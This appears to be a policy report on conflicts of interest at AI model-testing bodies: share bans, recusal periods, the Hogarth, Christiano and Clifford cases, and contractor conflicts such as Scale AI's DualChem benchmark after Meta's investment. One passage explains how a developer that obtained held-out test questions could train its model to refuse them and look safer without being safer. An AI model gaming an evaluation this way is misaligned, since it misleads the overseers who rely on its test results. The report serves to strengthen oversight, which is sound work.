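Giving up that growth was expensive. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is a nearly 225-fold increase, although new share issues would have reduced the gain on an early stake. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all". His case shows that an experienced investor will sometimes forgo a very large gain to do this work, but a body cannot count on finding many like him.

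Because the price was fixed, any increase in the shares' value by the time of the sale benefited the buyer instead of Hogarth. That would be harmless if the buyer were a charity or an unconnected investor, but much less so if it were a business partner. DSIT's register does not list the buyers or the dates of the sales. It also does not describe the Stability AI arrangement, so outsiders cannot tell whether he gave up the profits irrevocably or who would receive them.

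Hogarth also remained a general partner of Plural, an investment firm he co-founded. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, and out of AISI's procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest. He promised not to share confidential information from AISI with outside interests, but the terms rely on him to keep what he learns at AISI out of his other work at Plural. The agreement makes an exception where he counts as a minority passive investor in a collective fund, which appears to leave room for some indirect gain.

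Much depends on which holdings count as "in scope". Hogarth is a director of Unitary, which makes AI software for moderating online content, and of Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centres. Neither builds the kind of model that AISI mainly tests, so DSIT may well have been right to exclude them. But AISI's work has widened since 2023, and a holding that was irrelevant then may now be relevant. DSIT has published neither its reasoning nor a full list of the holdings it judged out of scope.

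The public could not see any of this until 18 October 2024, when DSIT published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), sixteen months after the agreement took effect. By then Hogarth had chaired AISI and its forerunner through their first year of testing. The February 2025 version shows his term ending on 9 December 2025, but The New York Times still described him as chair in May 2026. The agreement dealt well with his largest conflict and would be a good model for other recruits with private shares. Publishing it on the day of his appointment, with the buyers' names, would have answered most of the remaining questions.

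### Whether to ban developer shares outright

Several American regulators ban categories of investments rather than negotiate over each holding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bars employees who file disclosure forms, and their spouses and minor children, from holding interests in "significantly regulated" organisations. These are mainly companies that get at least 10% of their sales from products the agency regulates. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars its staff from owning securities in firms it directly regulates, such as brokers and exchanges. Staff must also get approval before making most other trades, and must generally hold what they buy for six months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies, including reactor operators, whose securities covered staff may not own.

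An agency's ban on owning certain stocks overrides the small-holdings exemptions. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of an employee of a bank regulator who buys $2,000 of bank stock in breach of the agency's rule. She cannot work on matters affecting that bank, even though $2,000 is far below the usual $15,000 limit.

The *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives American agencies two ways to impose such a ban. With OGE's agreement, an agency can issue a regulation that covers a group of staff. It can also order one person to sell a holding if stepping aside would stop her from doing the central part of her job, or if nobody else could readily do the work. She then normally has up to 90 days to sell. At a body with a handful of specialists in each kind of test, many holdings in developers would already meet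 that standard, so CAISSI could start ordering sales without waiting for a new regulation.

The case for a general ban is stronger for an evaluation body than for most agencies. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the list of banned holdings would be short and staff could still invest in nearly everything else. Managers would not have to check holdings before assigning each test, and a developer unhappy with a result could not point to an evaluator's shares in a rival. A formal ban would also help recruits get certificates of divestiture, since it would show that they had to sell.

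The main argument against requiring staff to sell their shares before they start is that it would make recruitment harder. AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, according to The New York Times. Some would refuse to also sell their old shares at a bad price. Anyone whose company did not allow a sale could not obey a ban on holding shares from the first day, so the ban might exclude the people who know most about the newest models.

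The list could also reveal whose models are being tested. If CAISSI suddenly added a little-known start-up, investors might guess that it was testing a powerful model from that company. The body could avoid this by banning staff from holding shares in any company that trains large general-purpose models, and telling them privately how the definition applies. It should not copy the FDA's 10% test, because a diversified company such as Alphabet could build some of the most capable models and still earn most of its money elsewhere.

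On balance, an evaluation body should ban developer shares for everyone who scores models, supervises those who do, or sees unreleased results. Recruits with private stock should get extra time to sell if they agree to a price fixed on their first day, as Hogarth did, and step aside from affected work until the sale is complete. Staff who only maintain general software could remain under the ordinary rules. The ban should also cover spouses and minor children. This will be unpopular with couples in which both partners work in AI, but without it an evaluator could transfer her shares to her husband.

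### A worked example

Suppose CAISSI wants to hire an engineer from developer A, a private company. She owns 20,000 shares that cost her $2 each and are now worth $100 each, or $2 million in all. She also has unvested options to buy 5,000 more shares at $40 each, worth $300,000 on paper, and she holds $400,000 in a diversified mutual fund.

She can keep the fund whatever its size, even if it holds some Alphabet and Microsoft shares. If she files Form 450, she does not have to list it. She must list the shares in A, without giving their value, and tell the ethics official about the options. No small-holdings exemption applies to the shares or the options. If she kept the shares, a 10% rise in their value would earn her $200,000, which is more than the $195,200 federal salary in IFP's cost model. CAISSI should not let her take any part in testing A's models while she holds them.

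If A lets her sell at the full price, her gain is $1.96 million. She would owe about $466,000 at the top federal rate of 23.8%, which includes the tax on investment income. With a certificate of divestiture, she can postpone all of that tax by reinvesting the whole $2 million by the deadline. If she kept $300,000 to buy a house, she would owe about $71,000 now. She must not sell before the certificate arrives, even if A's next organised sale closes first, so CAISSI has good reason to start the paperwork as soon as she accepts the job.

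Her options lapse if she resigns. If A offers to vest them early, she could buy the 5,000 shares for $200,000 and sell them for $500,000, but the $300,000 profit would normally be taxable pay, which the certificate does not cover. Unless the offer followed an established company policy, it could also count as an extraordinary payment from a former employer, which would bar her from working on matters involving A for two years. Since CAISSI wants her partly for her knowledge of A's models, she and CAISSI may both do better if she lets the options lapse.

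Suppose A will approve a sale only to one investor, who offers $80 a share. She would lose $400,000 on the shares and $300,000 on the options, together more than three and a half years of her new salary. The certificate would postpone the tax on her gain but would not make up the loss. She might reasonably prefer to keep the shares and work on other developers' models, though some tests of those models could also affect A.

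If A then went public at $100 a share and gave her the same terms Anthropic gave its staff, she could sell 2,000 shares on the first day. The other 18,000 would still be worth $1.8 million, 120 times the exemption limit. Once the lock-up ended, she could legally keep 150 shares, worth exactly $15,000 at $100 a share, but any rise in the price would put her over the limit, so she would do better to sell all her shares.

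## Decide who must step aside from which evaluation

An engineer who has sold every share in developer A may still have worked there until last month. She knows the people who built its next model, and some of her own code may be in it. Selling her shares does not change that, so the evaluation body has to keep her out of some tests, and it should work out which ones before assigning anybody. It can use the same procedure for each person and each piece of work:

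1. Name the matter, meaning the model or document concerned and the decision that the work will inform.
2. List the parties, including any company whose product the team will use as a comparison.
3. Record the person's ties to each party and to its close rivals, such as past jobs, shares, a partner's job or talks about future work.
4. Find the rule that covers each tie and calculate when the bar ends.
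5. Have an ethics official from outside the testing team decide, with written reasons for any exception.
6. Set up a screen, which is the set of barriers that keeps the person away from the work, and record it.

American rules leave much of the fifth step to the employee, who is usually the first to judge whether her past job creates a conflict of interest. This is risky at a testing body because her manager may know which company she worked for but not which models she worked on.

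### Which kinds of AI work count

Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, applies to every particular matter, including work on rules for a small class of companies. The civil rule on former employers applies only to particular matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation. Neither rule applies to broad policy for a large and diverse group, such as a plan for using AI in schools, because such policy is not a particular matter.

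The regulations do not mention AI tests. A pre-deployment test fits the specific-party category easily, since the developer has signed an agreement and supplied the model. The American testing center's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a less obvious fit, because anyone could download that model and Z.ai did not have to agree to anything. But the assessment focused on one company's product, so the safer reading is that Z.ai was a party.

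| Work | Likely category | Someone who left A within the past year and owns no shares | Someone who still owns shares in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of A's model | Specific party: A | Steps aside unless authorised | Steps aside unless exempt or holding a waiver |
| Test of rival B's model | Specific party: B | No automatic bar, but an official should decide | Steps aside if the result would directly and predictably affect A |
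| Comparison of A and B | Specific parties: A and B | Steps aside unless authorised | Steps aside unless exempt or holding a waiver |
| Test suite for every developer | General, until the team applies it to a named model | May usually take part | May have to step aside if the suite will affect a small class of developers |
| Guidance for the few largest developers | Particular matter of general application | May take part | Steps aside unless exempt or holding a waiver |
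| Guidance for everyone who uses AI | Probably not a particular matter | May take part | May take part |

Shared test suites are the hardest to classify. When a team writes 500 questions about network security for use on all future models, no developer is a party to the work, but A becomes one once the team picks 100 of them to test its next model. Even before then, design choices can favour one developer. A short time limit suits a fast model, and a test built around one developer's software tools suits that developer's models. A staff member who recently left A would know which choices help A. She may also know which published questions A has trained its models on, which the body badly needs to know. She could write questions and flag the ones A has trained on, while colleagues without ties choose the final set, the time limits and the pass marks, preferably before anyone knows whose model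 will be tested next.

Guidance has a similar weakness. If a draft standard describes a security practice that A already follows and B does not, adopting the standard could help A as much as a good test result. The one-year rule lets someone who recently left A work on that draft. The body could reasonably keep her off the clauses that some developers already meet and others do not.

### When a finding about a rival helps a former employer

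Suppose companies A and B plan to release competing coding models in the same month. Government testers find that B's safeguards fail, B spends six weeks repairing them, and some customers who would have waited for B sign contracts with A. The finding made money for A even though nobody tested A's model. An evaluator who used to work at A and hopes to return could have helped A by looking a little harder than usual for flaws in B's model.

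An alarming result could instead hurt both companies, by scaring off their customers or leading to rules that burden both. This uncertainty matters legally because section 208 requires a direct and predictable effect, not a speculative chain of events. In a market with dozens of sellers, it would be hard to show that one seller's trouble benefited any other in particular, but the link is much closer when a handful of developers sell near substitutes. The FDA asks its outside advisers about interests in competing products as well as in the drug under review, and an AI evaluation body should do the same.

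The one-year rule does not automatically cover this situation, because it applies only when the former employer is a party to the matter or represents one. But its catch-all provision lets an employee raise any other circumstance that might make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality.

If the body used the catch-all to keep every recruit away from every rival, someone who came from A for a two-year term could not test any leading model for half of that term. The body would lose less of her work by letting her help test B's model while a colleague without ties chooses the set-up, decides when to stop searching and signs off the score. She should step aside completely if the body will publish the result beside A's, or if the result could delay B's release.

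### How long the bar lasts and who can lift it

Under section 2635.502 of the US federal ethics regulations, a federal employee should stay out of specific-party matters involving a former employer for one year after leaving it if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. A reasonable person would almost certainly question the impartiality of someone who left A three weeks before testing A's model. The rule also covers the current employer of a spouse, parent or dependent child, for as long as that job lasts. An engineer on unpaid leave from A is still A's employee, so section 208 treats A's financial interests as her own, and the one-year period does not begin until she resigns.

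A one-year recusal period is short for this work because developers carry code, data and training methods from one model to the next. A researcher who left a developer fourteen months ago could end up testing safeguards she designed. An evaluation body should bar staff from assessing anything they helped build, however long ago they left.

Section 2635.503 sets a longer bar, two years from the date of payment, for people who received an extraordinary payment from a former employer before entering government. An extraordinary payment is one of more than $10,000 that the employer decided on after learning about the government job and that falls outside its established pay and benefits programme. If A gave a departing engineer a special $50,000 bonus on 1 March 2026, she would have to stay out of matters involving A until 1 March 2028. If A pays the same bonus to everyone who leaves after three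 years' service, only the one-year rule applies.

Officials can lift each of these bars, but on different grounds:

- **The one-year rule.** An agency official can authorise the employee to take part if the government's need for her outweighs the doubt about her impartiality. The official considers her relationship with the company, what the company stands to gain or lose, how much discretion she would have, how sensitive the matter is, how hard it would be to reassign, and whether a change in her duties would help.
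- **The two-year rule.** The head of the agency, or a delegate, can waive it in writing if the payment was too small to make a reasonable person question her impartiality.
- **Section 208.** The official responsible for her appointment can issue a written waiver after she has fully disclosed the interest, if it is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. She needs the waiver before she takes part.

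An authorisation under the one-year rule does not protect someone who still owns A's shares, because a civil rule cannot excuse a criminal conflict.

President Biden's ethics pledge also barred political appointees from specific-party matters involving their former employers for two years. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and no replacement appears to be in force as of December 2026. The pledge never applied to career staff, who do most of the testing, so revoking it mainly affects the leaders who decide what to test and publish.

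Britain and the EU rely more on case-by-case judgement. Once a civil servant at AISI has declared an interest, her department decides what she may work on. Article 11a of the EU Staff Regulations forbids an official to deal with a matter in which a personal interest could impair her independence. She must report the problem at once, and the Commission can take her off the matter. Neither the British civil service codes nor Article 11a sets a standard period for staying off work that involves a former employer. A department can therefore keep someone away for three years when that makes sense, but an outsider cannot tell whether it has been strict or lenient. AISI could publish a one-year minimum and still set longer periods in individual cases.

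### Recording the screen

American rules do not generally require recusals to be in writing, but a testing body should write a one-page record of each. The record should name the matter, the parties and the tie that prompted the recusal, give the start and end dates, and say who will receive any work that would have gone to the recused person. If the team's manager steps aside, her replacement should report to someone else on that test, and she should not rate anyone's performance on it.

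The body then has to remove her access to the model, the shared folders, the chat channels and the results, and check the access logs afterwards. Conversation is harder to control, because in a small office a colleague puzzled by A's model will be tempted to ask the person who used to work on it. When the team needs her answer, it could send her written factual questions through the ethics official and keep a copy of the replies. This would let the team use her knowledge without giving her a say in the result.

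### Paul Christiano's seat on the OpenAI board

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. When he joined the US institute in 2024, the one-year rule would no longer have kept him from testing OpenAI's models. His job at NIST was to design and run tests of advanced models for dangers to national security, and to contribute guidance on such tests and on reducing risks. In July 2026 Christiano described himself on his website as a technical adviser to the center and its former technical lead. He was also running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded.

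In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and owns a significant stake in it. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board and a member of the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. The announcement described his government post in the present tense, and a footnote said he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

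A recusal this broad avoids arguments over whether a given test affects OpenAI. Section 208 treats an organisation's finances as an employee's own if he serves as its director, even without pay, so the foundation's stake gives Christiano a conflict in any test of an OpenAI model, and possibly in tests of its rivals. Staying out of all evaluations avoids both conflicts. It also covers older ties that the one-year rule does not. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he once lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

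But the recusal leaves little of the job that NIST first gave him. He can no longer run tests. Guidance on how to run them is arguably part of "model evaluations", and guidance for the largest developers would affect OpenAI anyway, as would much of his advice on reducing risks. He could still do basic research on measurement or help train and recruit colleagues. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published a list of his remaining duties, an ethics agreement or a waiver.

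It is unclear whether Christiano still has the government post. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* referred to it in the past tense. Financial News said he had left the center but was still a senior technical adviser at a government safety office in the Commerce Department, which may be the same place. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him to podcast listeners on 16 November, he mentioned only Christiano's earlier leadership role in government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, confirmed the board seat a day later. The center could clear up whether he still works there by stating it on its website.

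The case for the appointment is that OpenAI gains an overseer who understands the dangers and says so. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could lower that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". In November he said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. Constantin notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, but the board seat does not seem to have silenced him.

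Critics quoted by Financial News worry that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation and are draining government and universities of expertise. A stronger objection is to holding both posts at once. Recusal limits what Christiano does for the government, but he still brings his knowledge of its tests to the committee overseeing OpenAI's safety work, and he may know what the testers look for and where their methods are weak. According to Financial News, he left Anthropic's oversight body when he joined the government in 2024. It would have been better to leave the government when he joined OpenAI's board, and the center would have lost little because he had so little work left to do there.

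### Matt Clifford's plan to stay at ARIA

The British case concerns ARIA, a research funder rather than a testing body. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, would become Anthropic's managing director for international affairs. According to The Stack, he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain ARIA's chair.

The government had already approved this. The science minister, Chris McDonald, later told Parliament that officials learned of the plan on 31 July. They assessed it under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, and in August agreed terms with the interim head of ARIA's sponsoring department. McDonald (2026) wrote that Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and that safeguards would stop Anthropic from gaining from what he learned at ARIA.

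Anthropic argued that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, did not control the relevant spending. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported that ARIA's executives made decisions on procurement and programmes. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA bought from Anthropic under a commercial licence, but that Anthropic said Clifford had no part in discussions about the purchase and could not see them. The same article noted that nobody had accused him of impropriety.

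Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was not persuaded. In her letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment the government had made and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. Clifford decided to resign two days later, after four days of public scrutiny. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

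Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, sent his own questions on 7 September in a letter titled *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked what criteria officials had used, whether they had considered how the arrangement would look, and whether they would publish their assessment. He requested a reply by 11 September, but none appears to be public.

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He gave the dates and described the terms, but did not include the assessment or say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal. He also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's process. The government was less open than it had been during Clifford's earlier role as the prime minister's AI adviser, when it published the terms it had agreed with him (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*).

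Clifford agreed to remain as chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). For those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to leave any discussion that might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit".

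The ban on partnerships was the best of these terms, because anyone could check it and it did not depend on Clifford noticing a conflict. The "disproportionate benefit" test is much weaker, since someone has to apply it to every discussion about AI. A deeper problem with the original plan was that keeping Clifford out of the executives' talks with Anthropic did not make the executives independent of him, because a chair leads the board that supervises them.

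The American rule on ordering staff to sell shares suggests an answer to Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal. If stepping aside would remove a central part of someone's job, or nobody else could readily do the work, the person should give up one of the two roles. Clifford's case is arguable under that test, since ARIA also funds work on subjects such as neurotechnology and climate. A chair of AISI who took the same job at Anthropic would clearly fail it. Clifford had also been vice-chair of AISI's external advisory board, which is closer to model testing than ARIA is, but neither committee asked about that role in its letter.

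### A small team with too many conflicts

Each of those cases involved one senior person, but a body's rules can also exclude half a team. Suppose 12 people at the American center, which ABC News calls "tiny", must compare the newest models from A and B. Within the past year, four of them left A and three left B. None owns shares or received an extraordinary payment.

Both developers are parties to the comparison, so all seven leavers should step aside, and five people would remain. Having the leavers test only the other developer's model would not solve the problem, because each group would have a reason to make its old employer's rival look bad. B's model would also face four such testers, and A's only three.

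If the comparison needs 60 person-weeks, the full team could finish in five weeks. The table shows the alternatives, assuming everyone works at the same speed and can do any task.

| Option | People available | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the five without ties | 5 | 12 weeks |
| Wait four months until some one-year bars expire | 9 | About 24 weeks, including the wait |
| Borrow three people, who arrive after two weeks | 5, then 8 | About 8 weeks |
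| Authorise one leaver from each developer | 7 | About 9 weeks |
| Borrow three people and authorise two leavers | 7, then 10 | Under 7 weeks |

The second row assumes that two former employees of each developer reach a year since leaving during the wait. Delay is the worst option here because both models would probably be on sale before the test began. If the developers allowed only 30 days, the five people without ties could do about 21 person-weeks of work, just over a third of the plan. They would do better to test one or two dangerous capabilities thoroughly than to rush through all of them.

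The assumption that people are interchangeable makes these figures too optimistic. If only one of the five knows biology, nobody can check her work. Specialists borrowed from another agency, a national laboratory or a university can fill that gap. They need the same conflict-of-interest checks as everyone else, because a professor may be consulting for A.

Authorisations are quicker, and the official's strongest argument for them would be that the work is hard to reassign. The best candidates are people who left a developer almost a year ago and never worked on the models under test. They could run fixed scripts and maintain the computers, while the five people without ties choose the set-ups and score the results. The official should authorise one former employee of each developer, so that neither company can complain that only its rival's former staff took part. The report on the comparison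 should disclose both authorisations.

The center should therefore start with the five, borrow specialists for the gaps, and authorise leavers only for routine tasks that would otherwise hold up the test. It could avoid some of this trouble by reviewing its recruitment earlier. If three of its four biology specialists come from A, it should hire the next one from elsewhere.

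## Engage contractors and outside experts who also serve AI developers

An evaluation body can make all its staff sell their shares in AI developers and still get a biased test from a contractor. Suppose CAISSI needs a test of what models know about chemical weapons, but its only chemist is busy, so it hires a company that also works for developers. If the company earns $2 million a year from CAISSI and $40 million from developer A, a harsh score for A's model could put the $40 million at risk. The main conflict is the company's, and it exists even if the company's employees own no shares in A and have no plans to work there. Section 208 does not cover these employees, because they do not work for the federal government.

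### Three conflicts in American procurement

Lawyers call this an organisational conflict of interest, and such conflicts fall into three categories under case law, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

Unequal access to information arises when a company learns something on one government contract that gives it an unfair advantage in competing for another. For example, a contractor that manages CAISSI's test records might see how rival contractors build their tests and what they charge, and then bid against them for the next contract.

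A company has a "biased ground rules" conflict of interest when it helps write the terms of a competition that it could then win. If CAISSI asks a company to specify what a good biosecurity test must include, the company could describe its own product.

A contractor has impaired objectivity when its judgement could affect its other business. The company that earns $40 million from developer A has this conflict when it scores A's model, and so does a company that tests safeguards it helped A design.

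A firewall, which keeps one group of employees from seeing another's files, can work well against unequal access to information. It does little for impaired objectivity, because the company has the same financial stake in the scores whichever employees assign them. For that conflict, CAISSI would do better to give the affected work to another contractor or do it in-house.

### The federal rules and their gaps

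The main rules are in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. The official in charge of a contract must look for organisational conflicts as early as possible and avoid, neutralise or mitigate any significant ones before awarding the contract. These rules cover nonprofits as well as companies. An agency head or senior delegate can waive the rules in writing.

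These rules are being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began issuing simplified versions of each part, including *Part 9* (2025). Agencies can apply a simplified part before it becomes a formal rule, and the official *FAR Overhaul* page lists which agencies have done so. An auditor should check which version governed a contract when CAISSI signed it.

The rewrite has not yet made the changes that matter most here. A January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would have moved the rules on organisational conflicts to a new subpart, 3.12, and defined the three categories. The FAR Council left that proposal for a separate process, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. In *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells describes the four formal proposals of June 2026,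 which include Part 3 but not Part 9.

Part 3 also covers conflicts among a contractor's own staff. The contractor must screen "covered" employees for financial interests that conflict with their work, prevent them from using non-public information for personal gain, and have each of them sign a non-disclosure agreement. But covered employees are those who help the government buy things, for instance by writing specifications or judging bids. A contractor's engineer whose job is testing an unreleased model would usually fall outside the definition, even if she owned shares in the model's developer.

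CAISSI can close this gap through its contracts. It could require everyone who works on a test to declare their holdings and recent employers, hold them to the same share ban as its own staff, and make the company report what it earns from each developer.

### Scale AI's agreement with the American institute

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's forerunner, chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale builds tests for companies and governments, and it has also sold AI developers much of the human-written and human-labelled data they use to train their models.

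Under the agreement, Scale and the institute would design tests together. According to Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, a developer of any size could then have Scale run the tests on its model and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing operation. But developers could also withhold bad results from the government.

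Four months later, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% non-voting stake. It also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, though he was to stay on Scale's board. Meta now owned nearly half of the company helping the government write tests that might cover Meta's own models. In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

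In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI, consisting of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested roughly 30 advanced models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when models identified a possible harmful use, they usually answered the question.

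Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions had to be new to the models and "held out", meaning kept from developers so that they could not train on them. If questions leaked, a developer could make its model look safer without making it more cautious about any other chemistry question. For example, if a model answers 80% of the 600 questions and its developer obtains 120 of them, the developer could train it to refuse those 120, which would lower the share it answers to 64%.

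All three organisational conflicts could arise here. Scale knows the questions and helped write the test, and Meta, one of the companies it might assess, owns much of its stock. Nobody has shown that Meta saw the questions or that Scale favoured Meta's models. Meta's shares carry no voting rights, which limits its control, and Fenkell said that the government chose chemistry as the subject and should make the final policy decisions. But Meta still benefits from Scale's profits, and a Scale founder who now works for Meta is an obvious channel for information or influence.

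Neither Scale's announcement nor FedScoop's account of the partnership mentions a safeguard against any of this. Procurement rules do not provide one either, because the partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation work together, and the law does not treat these as procurement contracts.

CAISSI could fix most of the problem by publishing a short addendum. CAISSI should keep the final question set and the answers on its own computers, score Meta's models itself, and bar Scale from discussing the tests with Wang or anyone else at Meta. Future agreements should let CAISSI suspend work if a developer buys a significant stake in the partner. Other governments need such terms too, since Scale signed a memorandum with South Korea's institute in October 2025, after Meta's investment.

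### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has written rules specifically for outside AI experts. The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people for two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. The AI Act defines "provider" broadly, so the ban extends well beyond the few companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, and includes small companies that sell software for screening job applicants. The Commission has to judge which contracts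 could affect a member's independence.

Members must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family. They do so when they apply, and must update the declaration before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The panel's secretariat publishes each member's declaration and CV, so journalists and rival developers can look for conflicts that officials missed, which they cannot do for ordinary AI Office staff. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

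The voting rules also limit what one biased member could do, because an alert about a risky model needs a majority of the panel, or at least 31 of its 60 members. For an ordinary task, however, the Commission can appoint one lead author and two contributors, so a single conflicted expert could greatly influence the report.

The regulation sets no waiting period between leaving a developer and becoming a member. Someone who resigned from OpenAI the day before her appointment could satisfy the ban on current employment, though she would have to declare the link if it could reasonably raise doubts. The regulation also doesn't automatically ban members from holding shares in developers, relying instead on disclosure and judgement. The AI Office could close both gaps by not assigning members to work on any company that employed them in the past year or in which they hold shares.

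The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the Act. They must be independent of providers, whether or not they sit on the panel. If the Commission picks a panel member, it must check whether the evaluation would bias her current panel work and, if so, reassign that panel work. But the duty to publish declarations covers only panel members. The Commission should extend it to every outside evaluator, because an evaluation could lead to a large fine.

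### What drug regulation adds

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has faced the same problem for longer. It relies on outside doctors and scientists to judge new drugs, and many of them have also worked for drug companies. Its revised policy on experts' competing interests, effective 1 May 2025, lets it restrict an expert's role or exclude them, depending on the kind of interest, how recent it is and what the expert would do for the agency (European Medicines Agency, 2024). For example, the agency could let an expert answer questions about a disease but not join the discussion of whether to approve a particular drug.

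Two cases at the EU's Court of Justice tested the earlier policy. One concerned the Commission's refusal to approve Aplidin, a cancer drug. A lower court annulled the refusal because advisers worked at a university hospital with ties to drug development. In *Germany v Pharma Mar* (2023), the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. The agency excluded drug companies' employees, but the court held that a university hospital did not become a drug company merely because it controlled an entity that might count as one.

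In the other case, *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the court annulled the regulators' refusal to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because an expert consulted during the review had ties to a rival product. The company had to show only a legitimate doubt about impartiality, not actual bias, even though the agency had a conflict-of-interest policy and had applied it.

The same principle could apply to the AI Office. If it fined developer A after an evaluation by someone who advised developer B, A could ask the court to annul the decision, and the AI Office might lose even if its findings about the model were correct. The Pharma Mar ruling is also relevant because many AI experts work at universities that own start-ups or take developers' money. The panel's declaration form should cover both kinds of tie.

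Strict rules can exclude useful experts. EFA (2025), a European federation of patients' groups, warned that the revised EMA policy could exclude patient representatives only because they had also advised companies on what patients need. AI testing also has few specialists. EMA's practice of limiting a person's role offers a compromise. An evaluation body could send written questions to an expert who consults for developer A, as it would to a recused employee, but not let her score A's model or a rival's.

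### How private assessors and regulated firms compare

Developers also hire outside assessors. The September 2026 White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check the signatories' safety controls. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right about the omission. An assessor could help a developer design a control and later approve it without breaking the accord.

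The developer usually decides how much an assessor sees. In guidance on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That may be good engineering, but it also lets a developer keep an assessor away from its weakest points. Some assessors reduce their dependence on developers by refusing fees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models from several leading developers, has said it does not take payment from them for this work, although it has accepted free access and computing credits.

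| Assessor | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What enforces independence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI or AISI | Taxpayers | The government, but developers can withhold unreleased models | Criminal law for US employees; civil service rules in Britain | Some results |
| CAISSI contractor | Taxpayers | CAISSI | Procurement rules and the contract | What CAISSI releases |
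| EU panel member | The Commission, for requested tasks | The Commission | Regulation 2025/454, with dismissal | Declaration, CV and most opinions |
| Private AI assessor | Usually the developer | The developer | The contract and any professional standards | What the contract allows |
| Auditor of a listed US company | The company | The board's audit committee | Federal law, with criminal penalties for wilful breaches | The audit opinion and the fees |
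| EU notified body | The AI provider | Usually the provider | The AI Act, with loss of status | Its official status, but not usually its full findings |

Companies pay their financial auditors, but under much stricter rules. Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an audit firm from starting an audit of a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or holder of a similar post worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. An auditor may still take such a job, but the firm then loses the client, which gives its partners a reason to discourage such moves.

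If the rule were applied to AI and an assessor's lead tester finished an evaluation of developer A's model in March 2026, then became A's head of safety in June, her old firm could not start another assessment of A until after March 2027. The rule would need to cover senior safety and research posts as well as finance posts. It would not stop every abuse, and audit firms have broken other rules, as when KPMG used leaked inspection plans.

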